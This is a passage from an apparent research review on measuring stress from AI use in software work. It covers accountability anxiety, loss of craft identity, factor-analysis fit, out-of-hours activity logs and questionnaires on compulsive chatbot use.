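*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) gives the most detailed account of burdens the scale does not cover. The researchers interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees, about a year after the company began to promote AI. Eight of the 21 already delegated substantial tasks, and three of them ran automated workflows of several steps. The researchers identified five costs: distress at constant uncertainty, heavier mental load, anxiety about accountability, disruption of craft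 identity, and loss of meaning and satisfaction.

*Accountability anxiety* is the worry of having to answer for work that one did not fully control. One senior developer had to connect notifications to both Android and iOS and had no idea how. He asked Claude to analyse the problem and propose solutions, and he stopped dreading the next day's task. But then he wondered whether the solution worked and whether he could stand behind it. "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong," he said.

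He was just as responsible for the code as before but knew less about how it came about. The company makes software for public health and taxation, where auditors may ask how a requirement became a feature, and its rules on AI were still incomplete. Some employees avoided AI because they did not know what the company allowed. Others checked the results to make up for the lost control, and one read them line by line. A colleague said everything "would be a lot faster" without responsibility for the code.

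On the old scale, the extra reading might raise this developer's overload score, but no item measures his worry. The closest is techno-complexity, which covers whether people know enough about the technology to do their job, and he knows how to use Claude.

*Craft identity disruption* is the loss of a professional identity built on making things. "Being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was," said one lead developer, who now prompts an AI and reads the result. Another had been proud of moving quickly through a code base with keyboard shortcuts, a skill that hardly matters any more. All ten software engineers described this loss, as did one of three architects, but none of the three testers or five senior managers did. The architect enjoyed having "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes, but he also called himself "just a prompt monkey".

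Techno-insecurity is the closest of the old stressors, but it doesn't capture the lead developer's regret about what his job has become. Its items are about being replaced, and he still has his job. He could truthfully give the lowest answer to every item. Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI itself and stress that these problems occur among people who accept the tools and see gains from them.

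The figure of ten out of ten calls for some caution. The interview guide included a prompt about being responsible for code one did not write, and anyone given that prompt would probably have something to say. Nineteen of the 21 interviewees had at least ten years in the industry, so their habits formed long before AI. They had volunteered through the director of the AI programme, and their company works under stricter rules than most. The interviews show that these burdens exist and how they arise, but measuring how common they are would require a survey.

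### What the old items cover

In *From Technostressors to AI-Stressors* (2025), Sapkota, Makkonen and colleagues searched 66 journal articles for stressors that the established list misses. They found all the established stressors, including overload in 39 articles, and proposed five new ones: unpredictable systems (8 articles), loss of autonomy (22), ethical conflict (20), erosion of relations between colleagues (20) and career disruption (4). They conclude that the established stressors are inadequate for AI.

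Only five of the 66 articles dealt mainly with generative AI, and eleven were about software that manages or monitors workers. This matters most for autonomy, because a driver who gets the next pickup from an algorithm loses control over the working day, while a developer who assigns tasks to agents loses control over how the work gets done.

The table sets the burdens from these studies beside the old scale. The last column is a judgement from the scope of each stressor.

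| Reported burden | Nearest old stressor | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and correcting AI output | Techno-overload | Partly. Items register more work, without saying what kind |
| Higher targets because "we have AI now" | Techno-overload | Partly. Items blame the technology for the pace |
| Losing the easy tasks that gave a rest | Techno-overload | No |
| Maintaining code one does not understand | Techno-complexity | Partly. Items concern skill with the tool, not grasp of its output |
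| New models and tools every few weeks | Techno-uncertainty | Yes, though agreement need not mean stress |
| Fear of losing one's job to AI | Techno-insecurity | Yes |
| Doubt about the future of the profession | Techno-insecurity | Partly. Items concern one's own job |
| Learning about AI in one's free time | Techno-invasion | Partly |
| Answering for work one did not control | Techno-complexity | No |
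| Loss of craft identity and satisfaction | Techno-insecurity | No |
| Unclear rules on data and copyright | None | No |
| Fewer conversations with colleagues | None | No |

The old technostress items cover learning a technology, keeping up with it and being hurried by it. They are weakest on responsibility for the technology's output and on what the person used to enjoy doing, the two things that change most when someone delegates work to AI.

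### Do the items still form five groups?

A reworded scale also needs evidence that its items cluster as intended. The usual test is *confirmatory factor analysis*. The researcher assigns items to factors beforehand, and the model predicts how strongly each pair of items should correlate. Suppose two overload items have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7. Their predicted correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the item with 0.7 belonged to a different factor, and the two factors correlated at 0.5, the prediction would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28. Software finds the loadings and factor correlations whose predictions best match the observed correlations, and fit indices measure the remaining mismatch.

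Two of these indices appear in most papers. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model does than one in which all items are unrelated, and researchers like to see about 0.95 or more. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit for each degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size, and about 0.06 or less counts as good. Published values for AI scales, and for one scale on technology in general, look like this:

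| Scale | What the model tested | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reworded AI stressors, Romanian adults | Subscale totals, with anxiety and depression | 0.988 | 0.043 |
| Challenge and hindrance stress from AI, preschool teachers | Single items, nine factors | 0.990 | 0.017 |
| AI Anxiety Scale | Single items, four factors | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Stress from technology in general, community health workers | Single items, five factors, after changes | 0.913 | 0.085 |

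The Romanian fit indices are excellent, but they don't test whether the 23 items belong in five groups. Lițan entered each person's total for each stressor, which assumes that grouping. If half the invasion items had really measured overload, the indices might not have shown it. Uncertainty was only weakly related to the other stressors, with a loading of 0.31 on general technostress. The loading was 0.35 in Chile, so the rewording has not fixed this old weakness.

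*Preschool teachers' AI adoption and occupational well-being* tests individual items, and the fit is nearly perfect. Its scale separates pressure that people take as an opportunity (challenge) from pressure that gets in their way (hindrance). It doesn't divide stress by source, so its good fit isn't evidence for or against the five stressors. The paper reports an average variance extracted of 0.60 for the challenge items, but their four loadings (0.691, 0.785, 0.629 and 0.792) give 0.53, which is still above the conventional threshold of 0.5.

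The AI Anxiety Scale measures fear of AI rather than stress from working with it. Its fit comes from *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students. The last row shows how researchers modify a model that fits poorly. *Computer self-efficacy and technostress as independent predictors of job burnout* dropped two burnout items with low loadings and let the errors of five pairs of similar items correlate. The resulting fit was only just acceptable. Such changes can be reasonable, but each one fits the model more closely to its sample, and the model may not fit a new sample as well.

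The best-known scale reworded for AI at work still has no published item-level test in the Romanian data. De Souza Santos and colleagues plan to examine how their scales perform once they have about 75% more respondents.

### New stress or old workload?

Even a scale with five clean factors may measure something that other questionnaires already cover. Techno-overload from AI could be ordinary workload, reported by people who happen to use AI. One respondent in the survey of software professionals had to take over data science work after layoffs that the company attributed to AI. That person might well agree that AI forces people to work more, even though the overload comes from covering for a missing colleague.

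The *heterotrait-monotrait ratio* (HTMT) is a test of discriminant validity for such cases. Let $\bar r_{AB}$ be the average correlation between items from two different scales, and $\bar r_A$ and $\bar r_B$ the average correlations within each scale. Then

$$\text{HTMT} = \frac{\bar r_{AB}}{\sqrt{\bar r_A \, \bar r_B}}$$

In an invented example, AI overload items correlate at 0.60 with one another, and ordinary workload items at 0.50, for an average of 0.55. If items from one scale correlate with items from the other at 0.45, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. Researchers commonly require a value below 0.85, or below 0.90 for closely related concepts, so the scales count as distinct. If that correlation were 0.52, the ratio would be 0.95. The items would then correlate almost as strongly across scales as within them, and researchers might as well use the ordinary workload items.

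Readers can also calculate the ratio from figures that papers usually report, because it equals the correlation between two total scores divided by the square root of the product of their (standardised) alphas. In the Romanian data, overload and invasion correlate at 0.673 and have alphas of 0.881 and 0.810, so the ratio is 0.673 / 0.845 = 0.80. The two stressors are closely related but pass the test. For invasion and insecurity, the ratio is 0.72.

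These values only compare the stressors with one another. The more important comparisons, with workload and general job insecurity, are missing because Lițan measured neither. The survey by de Souza Santos and colleagues includes a separate set of questions on career insecurity, so their data should show whether techno-insecurity differs from career insecurity.

Sapkota and colleagues separate career disruption, which concerns a person's long-term prospects, from techno-insecurity, which concerns the present job, but there is reason to doubt that the two will differ much. Their definition of career disruption mentions job security, and their definition of techno-insecurity mentions career stability. If the definitions overlap, respondents can't be expected to keep the concepts apart.

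AI anxiety is easier to distinguish from techno-insecurity, at least in theory. One item in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* expresses the fear that AI "will replace someone's job". A developer with a secure position may agree out of concern for others. A techno-insecurity item about having to update one's skills to avoid being replaced concerns the respondent's own job. General job insecurity is broader because it includes the fear of losing work to a merger or a recession. A useful survey would ask the same people whether they expect to lose their job within a year and whether they expect to lose it because of AI. If nearly everyone gave the same answer to both questions, the reworded scale would add little to a question that labour researchers have asked for decades.

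### One person, one sitting

Most studies that link AI technostress to exhaustion or anxiety measure both with the same questionnaire. As in the US survey of exhaustion, people's mood that day may raise the correlation. Answering habits may too, since some people tend to agree with any statement, and others notice where the questions are heading and keep their answers consistent. Methodologists call this effect *common-method bias*.

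A small model shows how much it can matter. Let a stressor score and a strain score each depend partly on what they are meant to measure and partly on a shared influence such as mood. With standardised scores,

$$r = a_1 a_2 \rho + b_1 b_2$$

Here $\rho$ is the true correlation between stressor and strain, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are how strongly each score reflects its concept, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are how strongly the shared influence affects each score. If both $a$ values are 0.8, both $b$ values are 0.4 and the true correlation is 0.2, the correlation in the survey will be 0.64 × 0.2 + 0.16 ≈ 0.29, and more than half of that comes from the shared influence. If the true correlation were zero, the survey correlation would still be 0.16.

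In the Romanian study, overload, invasion, complexity and insecurity correlated with anxiety and depression at between 0.21 and 0.30. The model's 0.4 is only an assumption, but it shows that correlations of this size can arise without a strong link between AI and mental health. Structural equation modelling and good fit indices, which Lițan argues help against the bias, do little to address it because a model fits equally well whether stress or mood makes people's answers move together.

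Techno-uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with anxiety (0.004) and depression (0.043), which suggests that respondents were not simply agreeing with every item. Mood could still explain some of the other correlations, since people can confirm in any mood that software keeps changing. The wording of strain items also matters, because anyone who dislikes AI will tend to agree both with statements that blame it for overload and with statements that blame it for exhaustion.

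A better design takes the outcome from another source. *Understanding AI Technostress and Employee Career Growth from a Socio-Technical Systems Perspective* (2026) uses a two-stage survey of 326 employee-supervisor pairs, in which employees reported their stress and supervisors rated the employees' career growth. The results largely supported the proposed model, though some paths were only marginally significant. This method suits outcomes a manager can see, but a manager is poorly placed to rate whether someone lies awake over code they approved. Measuring that requires something like sick leave, sleep records or the hormone measurements mentioned earlier.

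### Who sets the pace?

The overload item becomes "I am forced by AI to work much faster" when reworded for AI. In the survey of software professionals, one person wrote that "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster" and that the bosses had given them more to do in less time. Another reported that management expected quicker delivery because the company had AI. In both cases, the pressure came from managers who expected AI to speed up the work, rather than from the AI itself.

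Other people speed up without being told to. One of the Danish engineers found that being able to do more made him feel that he had to. A researcher interviewed by Högemann and colleagues said that coworkers who use AI skilfully and finish sooner put pressure on everyone else. Someone with four agents running may hurry because the agents keep finishing. All of these people could answer 4 out of 5, but they would need different remedies: a talk with the manager, a change in how the team compares its members, or fewer agents.

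The ambiguity can also lower scores. A careful respondent who blames the manager will disagree with the item, since the AI isn't forcing anything. Suppose one company sets harsh targets and says they come from the board, while another sets milder ones and presents them as what AI makes possible. The second company could get the higher technostress score.

The original item had this problem too, because email never forced anyone to do anything either. But the distinction between the technology and the employer mattered less for email, since the messages mostly came from the same people who set the deadlines. An agent can ask questions and deliver work on its own, so it can be a separate source of pressure. Vornanen (2026), in *Challenge and Hindrance Appraisals and Causal Attributions in AI-induced technostress*, asks knowledge workers to describe particular incidents and studies what they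 hold responsible. A questionnaire could similarly split the item in two, for instance "My employer expects more from me because I use agents" and "My agents produce work faster than I can deal with it".

### Reword the scale or write a new one?

The main argument for rewording the items instead of writing a new scale is that the results can be compared with nearly two decades of research on the same five stressors. The reworded subscales have also remained reliable, the questionnaire is short enough to use in a busy office, and software professionals have described four of its five stressors without being prompted. *The dark side of GenAI in the workplace* argues on theoretical grounds that generative AI may intensify existing stressors, such as complexity when people struggle to use it and insecurity when they doubt their own competence.

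Scores on the reworded items are less comparable with older scores than they look. A team's average on "AI" items in 2026 and another team's average on "this technology" items in 2008 come from different questions, and no one can tell how much of the difference between them is due to the wording. Researchers could easily find out by giving a random half of a sample the old wording and the other half the new one. Any difference in averages beyond sampling error would then be due to the wording, and comparing the two halves would also show whether the items cluster in the same way.

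The argument for new scales rests on the uncovered rows in the table. An item about learning new software can't be reworded to measure the fear of answering for an agent's mistake. But interview studies have proposed many new concepts, and nobody has shown that people experience them separately. Unpredictability, unreliability and intransparency may be one complaint, that users can't tell what the system will do. Sapkota and colleagues list the same 20 articles in support of both ethical conflict and social erosion. This may be a mistake, since their text discusses other articles under ethical conflict, but it makes the difference between the two hard to check. The Digital Stressors Scale is another reason for caution, because its ten categories rank people in nearly the same order as the old five.

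For now, researchers should keep the old items, say exactly which kind of AI they refer to, and add a few items on what the old ones miss: checking, responsibility, employers' expectations and the loss of valued work. They should then test whether the new items explain anything beyond the old scores and ordinary workload. Exhaustion is a reasonable outcome to predict for checking and responsibility, but it may be the wrong one for craft identity. A developer who no longer recognises the job may be well rested and deliver everything on time, and the effect might first appear as a decision to leave the profession.

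## Techno-invasion when the agent keeps working

Another developer may love the new job and sleep badly. The part of the Technostress Creators scale that should detect this is techno-invasion, which has four items. In paraphrase, respondents rate whether "this technology" means that they:

- spend less time with their family
- have to stay in touch with work even on holiday
- have to give up holidays and weekends to keep up with new technology
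- feel that it invades their personal life

Some researchers use only three of these items. Chen's Chinese version dropped the family item, but the three-item Italian version in *Prevalence and health correlates of Onine Fatigue* keeps it, so two three-item scores can be averages of different questions.

### Phones, email and the person at the other end

*Technostress: Technological Antecedents and Implications* (Ayyagari and colleagues, 2011) linked every page of its questionnaire to a list of what counted as technology, which included mobile phones, pagers, BlackBerrys, email, voicemail, instant messaging, databases and office software. With most of the portable devices, the intrusion comes from another person, as when somebody dials a pager.

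The usual explanation of the harm starts with a manager or customer who expects an answer in the evening, or a worker who believes they do. The worker keeps the phone close and goes on thinking about the job. They get little *psychological detachment* (mentally switching off from work), so they recover poorly and start the next day still somewhat tired. *New Technologies Smart, or Harm Work-Family Boundaries Management?* warns that people who can't disengage in their leisure time may not recover properly.

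*Telepressure* is a worker's preoccupation with work messages and urge to answer them quickly. Researchers measure it separately from what other people demand. *Does workplace telepressure get under the skin?*, the plan for a study of telepressure and well-being in daily life, also includes items on demands, such as "I am expected to respond to e-mail messages immediately" and one about being contacted outside regular working hours. Two people with the same undemanding boss could answer these items the same way and still differ a lot in telepressure.

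### Nobody is waiting for a reply

Suppose an agent stops at eleven in the evening to ask a developer which of two database designs to use. Nobody will complain if the developer answers in the morning. But by waiting until eight, the developer loses nine hours of the agent's work. Some subscriptions also limit use over a few hours or a week, and any unused allowance expires at the end of that period. An idle agent can then feel like waste, even to someone with no urgent task for it.

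Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley saw some of this at a US technology company that had not made AI compulsory. One of them told Counts, in an interview for the university, that she had sat in on meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. Employees prompted AI during lunch and meetings, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026) adds that they did so just before leaving their desks, so that agents could work while they were away. DIGIT, a technology news site, describes a "quick last prompt" that could come in the evening or at the weekend.

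Overnight agent runs aren't typical everywhere. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers working on large companies' production software mostly gave agents small tasks that took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. An agent doing tasks this short finishes at midnight only if its user was still working a minute earlier. Work can still fill the evening, because sending another prompt takes so little effort.

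The questions about demands don't fit either situation well. Nobody expects the developer to reply to the agent, so the item on email gets the lowest answer. For the item on being contacted, respondents have to decide whether a notification from their own agent counts. Demands from other people could return if managers learn that agents run overnight and start expecting results by morning.

### Reading the four items for agents

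The family item is about the amount of time spent with family. Ten two-minute checks take only 20 minutes out of an evening but interrupt it ten times. Someone who checked from the sofa may think they lost no family time and disagree with the item, even if their partner would answer differently.

Answers to the holiday item depend on how respondents read "have to". A developer who checks her agents from the beach because she wants to see the results can truthfully disagree, since nobody requires it. Another might count a self-imposed plan as an obligation and agree. The item works well when a customer's deadline depends on the agent, because then someone is waiting for the work.

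People who use agents may well agree with the item about keeping up with new technology, though the cause would be the stream of new tools rather than an agent running at night. Doug Sims, a senior software engineer at Paramount, told LeadDev that he feels "compelled to be doing side projects and learning constantly" and that his weekends disappear. But he also compared himself to a child in a sweet shop, and someone who enjoys the learning that much may not call it giving up a weekend.

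The last item, about invasion of personal life, is broad enough to cover agent checks of any kind. However, respondents have to judge whether their personal life has been invaded, and they may not feel invaded by something they started themselves. Eren Celebi, an engineer at the advertising firm WPP, told LeadDev that he codes later into the day, "not because I'm told to do so", but because he can't get up from the computer. Not being told to work late would lower his invasion score, and his difficulty getting up may be a sign of compulsive use, which other questionnaires cover.

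Nadia, a hypothetical developer, works from home with three agents. She checks on them after dinner, twice during a film, before brushing her teeth and again when her phone buzzes at 11:40. On Sunday mornings she reads what they have done. Nobody has asked her to do this, and she finds it exciting. She answers 2 to the first three items and 1 to the last, so her average is 1.75, below the 1.91 in the original US data. Her colleague doesn't use agents, but his manager emails him two Sundays a month and he resents it. He answers 3, 5, 2 and 5, so his average is 3.75.

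Nadia answered honestly, and under the transactional model of stress her score is right. Fischer and colleagues explain that a demand is a stressor only if the person judges it harmful, and that someone who wants more stimulation may welcome a heavier workload. *New Technologies Smart, or Harm Work-Family Boundaries Management?* also found that using technology for work in one's free time is sometimes associated with work enriching family life, mainly among men who see work as central to their identity.

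But recovery may not depend on whether she chose to check. Some employees in the Berkeley study found their breaks less refreshing even though they had chosen to fill them with work. If Nadia thinks about her agents until midnight, she may detach from work as little as her colleague does on a bad Sunday. The invasion items don't measure whether she manages to switch off. Researchers could add an item such as "In the evening I forget about my agents" and test whether it predicts tiredness the next day among people with low invasion scores.

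### What the activity logs show

Computer records may show intrusion that people don't report. The figure most often quoted in the press is a 19.6% rise in out-of-hours commits, which are code changes saved outside a developer's ordinary schedule. It comes from a white paper by Multitudes, a New Zealand company that sells tools for tracking engineering teams. According to the Tech Waka Podcast's *27% More Productive or Just Working Weekends?* (2026), the company followed more than 500 developers, surveyed hundreds of leaders and conducted interviews over 15 months. Developers also merged 27.2% more *pull requests*, which are packages of code approved for inclusion in a project.

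The figure is based on a count of commits, which doesn't measure working time, though the podcast's summary presents it as "20% more out-of-hours work". *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports, from data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, that commits rose by 40% with autocomplete tools, by 140% with interactive agents and by 180% with autonomous ones. If a developer makes 100 commits a month, eight of them in the evening, and keeps the same schedule while commits rise by 140%, evening commits go from eight to about 19 with no extra working time.

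The same reasoning applies to the Multitudes figures. If commits in those teams rose as much as merged pull requests, the out-of-hours share fell. For example, a share of 10% would have fallen to 10% × 1.196 / 1.272 ≈ 9.4%. The company's interviews are better evidence of longer hours. Its founder, Lauren Peate, told Scientific American that pressure to get more done seemed to be making people work longer. She attributes this to what businesses expect in the AI era, and the magazine points to years of layoffs and demands for efficiency. The article also notes that the report doesn't prove AI caused the changes.

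Deadlines are another confound. LeadDev's *How engineering leaders can dictate AI success* (2026) reports that, in the Multitudes data, junior and intermediate developers used AI more in the busy period before a launch, while senior developers largely paused their adoption. A launch can therefore increase both AI use and late nights among junior staff. However, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits containing AI code were slightly more likely than matched human commits to fall outside working hours, but less likely to fall in the 30 days before a release, so deadlines probably don't explain the whole pattern.

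The most careful study of working time is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It uses records from 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, and bases its estimates on the 564 who were active in at least three months. It compares each developer's activity before and after they started using AI, and includes 113 people who never adopted the tools in the comparison. An event counted as off-hours if it was more than five hours from the developer's own reference hour on weekdays in 2024. If that hour is 2 pm, off-hours means before 9 am or after 7 pm.

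Off-hours activity rose from 7% to 11% of events, active weekend days from 0.3 to 0.6 a month, and active days overall from 14.1 to 15.2 a month. The time between a developer's first and last event of the day grew by about 40 minutes after adoption. He et al. warn that these measures overstate any change in hours worked, because each additional pull request, commit or review leaves a timestamp.

A small calculation shows how strongly this can affect the daily span. If someone works eight hours and leaves $n$ timestamps at random moments, the expected time between the first and the last is

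$$\text{span} = 8 \times \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

In a rough model, four timestamps a day give an average span of 4.8 hours between the first and the last, and six give 5.7. The company's average span rose from 4.7 hours in early 2025 to 5.6 in April 2026, so more timestamps alone could explain the increase. Real timestamps come in clusters, so the model is imprecise, but it suggests that the increase is weak evidence of a longer day.

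The off-hours share is stronger evidence, because extra events spread over an unchanged schedule would leave it at 7%. But a developer who shifted the whole day later would raise the share without working more, because the reference hour stays fixed at its 2024 value. Although the share rose by four percentage points, the number of off-hours events roughly tripled if total events nearly doubled, as commits did. The weekend figure also doubled, but the increase is about one extra active weekend day every three months.

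The company's target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer is a limited problem for the comparison because developers who never used AI had the same target. He and colleagues also compared people within the same month, which removes pressure that everyone shared. The study can't rule out that enthusiasm led some developers to both take up AI and begin working evenings in the same month. The company set no limits on AI use, so developers can't have been working late to use up expiring allowances.

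Enthusiasm matters because much of the extra work is optional. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), respondents described much of their use of coding agents as exploration, unfamiliar work or tasks they would otherwise have put off. Only one of 44 said that the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. Someone who spends Saturday on such a task has worked longer because of AI, but might still do so if their employer cut the team's targets.

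Outside software, the evidence is mixed. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer activity, analysed data on 163,638 employees from 2023 to 2025. LeadDev reports that productive hours rose 46% on Saturdays and 58% on Sundays, which the study attributes to AI. Most office workers do little at the weekend, so these increases may amount to only a few minutes, and LeadDev says it isn't clear how much is due to the technology and how much to changes in business. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on recorded hours in any occupation. However, they studied chatbots rather than agents, and recorded hours may miss a salaried worker checking a phone in bed.

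### Logs and scores as measures

People's own reports of time spent suggest that logged hours and invasion scores won't agree. In *Technostress and time spent online*, a survey of teachers and students, invasion correlated at 0.13 with using technology for academic work on weekdays and at 0.20 at weekends. Even the larger correlation amounts to only 4% shared variance. People who used technology more for other purposes at weekends felt less invaded, which fits Nadia's low score, but the correlation was only −0.11.

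The main advantage of a log over a questionnaire is that it doesn't depend on how people feel about their evenings. But when people use agents, a timestamp may record the agent's work instead of the person's. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company where the coding agent commits under the engineer's identity. Of 1,019 commits, 293 carry a label naming an AI co-author, but only two of the five developers use the label. Someone who gives an agent a task at 6 p.m. and goes to bed at 10 can appear to have worked until 3 a.m. The problem is growing. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that in projects with at least one commit traceable to an agent, such commits rose from 1.6% to 6.7% of non-bot activity between December 2025 and March 2026.

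He and colleagues checked for this by counting only pull requests opened and reviews written, which they say agents don't author, and found the same pattern. Commits and pull requests also leave out work people do without changing any code. Alon Sabi, a backend developer, told LeadDev that he now goes for walks while planning what to ask for next. A log would show these walks as breaks, although he may be fully absorbed in work. Nadia's five evening checks would also be missing from the commit log unless one ended in a commit.

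A better log would record when people type a prompt, answer an agent's question or approve a change. The AI usage logs that He and colleagues had were monthly totals, so they didn't include these times. Prompt times would show when Nadia acts, but not when she only looks at the agent's work. They also wouldn't show whether a prompt at nine in the evening was part of a longer workday or came after she had taken the afternoon off to look after a child.

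Such a log is also surveillance. Fischer and colleagues' list of stressors that technology causes at work includes the prospect of having one's interactions with technology tracked, and *A new scale to assess technostress levels in an Italian banking context* describes an expanded technostress inventory with a category for monitoring by IT. An employer who collects evening timestamps to protect people's evenings may therefore add to their stress.

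People may also change their behavior when they know it is being counted. A developer worried about looking overworked can save changes in the evening and submit them at nine the next morning. Others may inflate their activity, as in the "tokenmaxxing" that de Souza Santos and colleagues mention, where employees increase their visible use of AI to appear productive. Questionnaires have a milder version of this problem, because people who doubt that their answers are anonymous may understate how much work intrudes on their lives. Researchers could reduce the risk by letting workers keep their own prompt logs and send someone outside the company only a weekly count of evening prompts and their answers on invasion and detachment.

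## Questionnaires for compulsive use and dependence

Researchers have separate questionnaires for people who struggle to stop, like Eren Celebi, the engineer who can't get up from the computer. The oldest are based on the criteria psychiatrists use for alcohol, drugs and gambling. The newest cover chatbot use, and Vasiliu (2026) counted at least seven such questionnaires in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*.

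Many of the new scales have "dependence" in their names but measure compulsive use, or a mixture of the two. *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* defines dependence on generative AI as uncontrollable overuse that harms daily life. This definition would exclude a developer who can no longer code without an agent but has no trouble stopping at the end of the workday.

In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that definitions and measures often didn't match. Several studies of dependence defined it as addiction or compulsive use, and a few gave no definition. Twenty of the 37 surveyed college or university students, so these studies provide little evidence about people at work.

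### From alcohol and gambling to chatbots

The psychologist Mark Griffiths described behavioural addiction (addiction to an activity rather than a substance) through six components. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. *Salience* means that the activity dominates a person's thoughts. *Tolerance* is needing more of it to get the same effect, and *withdrawal* is feeling bad when it stops. *Conflict* is interference with the rest of life. *Relapse* covers failed attempts to cut down, and *mood modification* is using the activity to change how one feels.

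Tolerance and withdrawal come from pharmacology, where they describe a body that has adapted to a drug. Their meaning is less clear for software. A drinker who now needs four glasses instead of one has developed tolerance. A developer who ran one agent in January and runs four in June may want more stimulation, or may have learned to manage four.

In 1998 the psychologist Kimberly Young adapted the criteria for pathological gambling to the internet. Gert-Jan Meerkerk and colleagues published the Compulsive Internet Use Scale in 2009. Its 14 questions cover how often people find it hard to stop, fail to cut down, neglect their duties or lose sleep because of the internet. In 2010, in *Is Mobile Email Addiction Overlooked?*, Ofir Turel and Alexander Serenko applied the idea to email on mobile devices, which employers often provide. When an employer supplies the device and expects quick answers,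 it is hard to tell a compulsion from a job requirement, and the same problem arises with AI agents.

The DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, lists Internet Gaming Disorder as a condition that needs further study. The proposed diagnosis requires at least five of nine criteria within 12 months, including preoccupation, withdrawal and tolerance. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 recognises Gaming Disorder, which has three core features: impaired control, giving gaming priority over other activities, and continuing despite negative consequences. These do not include tolerance or withdrawal. Neither manual contains a diagnosis for AI use.

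The AI scales are mostly adapted from these older instruments. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale follows the gaming criteria. A six-item scale for conversational AI adapts the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, and a three-item scale for generative AI derives from one for WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. A scale for adolescents rewrites symptoms of smartphone addiction. Vasiliu warns that this can become circular. If researchers insert "ChatGPT" into statements about addiction and find that some people agree, they have assumed that AI use can be an addiction without testing it.

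### Four scales compared

| Scale | Items | Factors | Samples | Intended concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | One, in a Turkish version | 1,040 adults in Taiwan | Addiction-like use of ChatGPT |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 11 | Several, including preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal | Community samples | Dependence on any generative AI tool |
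| LLM-D12 | 12 | Two: instrumental and relationship dependency | 526 users in the UK, 386 in Spain | Reliance on a language model for thinking, and for company |
| PUGenAIS-9 | 9 | One | 1,508 and 1,426 adults in China and the United States | Gaming-disorder symptoms, applied to generative AI |

Even scores on the same scale may not be comparable. One Turkish team gave 391 adults a version of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale with four answer options, from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Another, in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (2026), gave 301 adults a version with five. Someone who answered "agree" to every statement in the four-option version would score 33, the same as someone who chose the neutral midpoint every time in the five-option version.

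In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) deliberately moved away from measuring addiction symptoms. They argue that people turn to language models for efficiency, support or help with thinking, and that clinical criteria could make ordinary behaviour look like an illness. Six of their items cover instrumental dependency, such as "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making", and the other six cover relationship dependency, such as treating the model as a genuine companion. In their view, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong.

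Splitting the scale in two helps distinguish people who use AI for different reasons. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, point out that on a single severity scale, someone who uses AI intensively to save time can get the same score as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. In their Spanish data, the two kinds of dependency shared only about 32% of their variance, and the heterotrait-monotrait ratio was 0.65, below the usual limit of 0.85.

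The Spanish version fit less well than the paper's abstract suggests. Its RMSEA was 0.10, well above the usual cutoff of 0.06. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the index, which can be too strict for models with few degrees of freedom. But they treated 0.08 as a poor fit when planning their sample, and the whole confidence interval, from 0.089 to 0.114, lies above that. The two factors are probably distinct, though the items within them don't group as neatly as the model requires.

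Both teams also left out light users, accepting only people who said they used their main language model almost daily or depended on it significantly. An employer therefore can't use averages from these samples as a norm for the whole staff.

Some instrumental items measure reliance rather than dependence. In one, respondents say they turn to the model for decisions they could make alone with some effort. According to *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026), this item measures cognitive offloading, or leaning on the model to save mental effort. People who agree with it are saying they can manage without the model. Another item covers feeling uneasy about deciding without the model, which is closer to dependence.

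The fourth scale comes from Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*. They wrote 40 statements from the nine gaming criteria, 12 interviews and two focus groups, reduced them to 31, and kept the best-performing statement for each criterion. The nine-statement scale is short enough for a busy workplace, but each criterion depends on the wording of one statement, with no second one to average out a misreading.

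### Is it addiction?

In *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (*Addictive Behaviors*, 2025), Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux rejected the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". At least four scales for it existed by then, all following the criteria for substance use disorders. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and *functional impairment*, which means trouble with ordinary life such as holding down a job. They found no robust evidence of this kind for chatbots. They compare the alarm to earlier moral panics about new technology and fear that it will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

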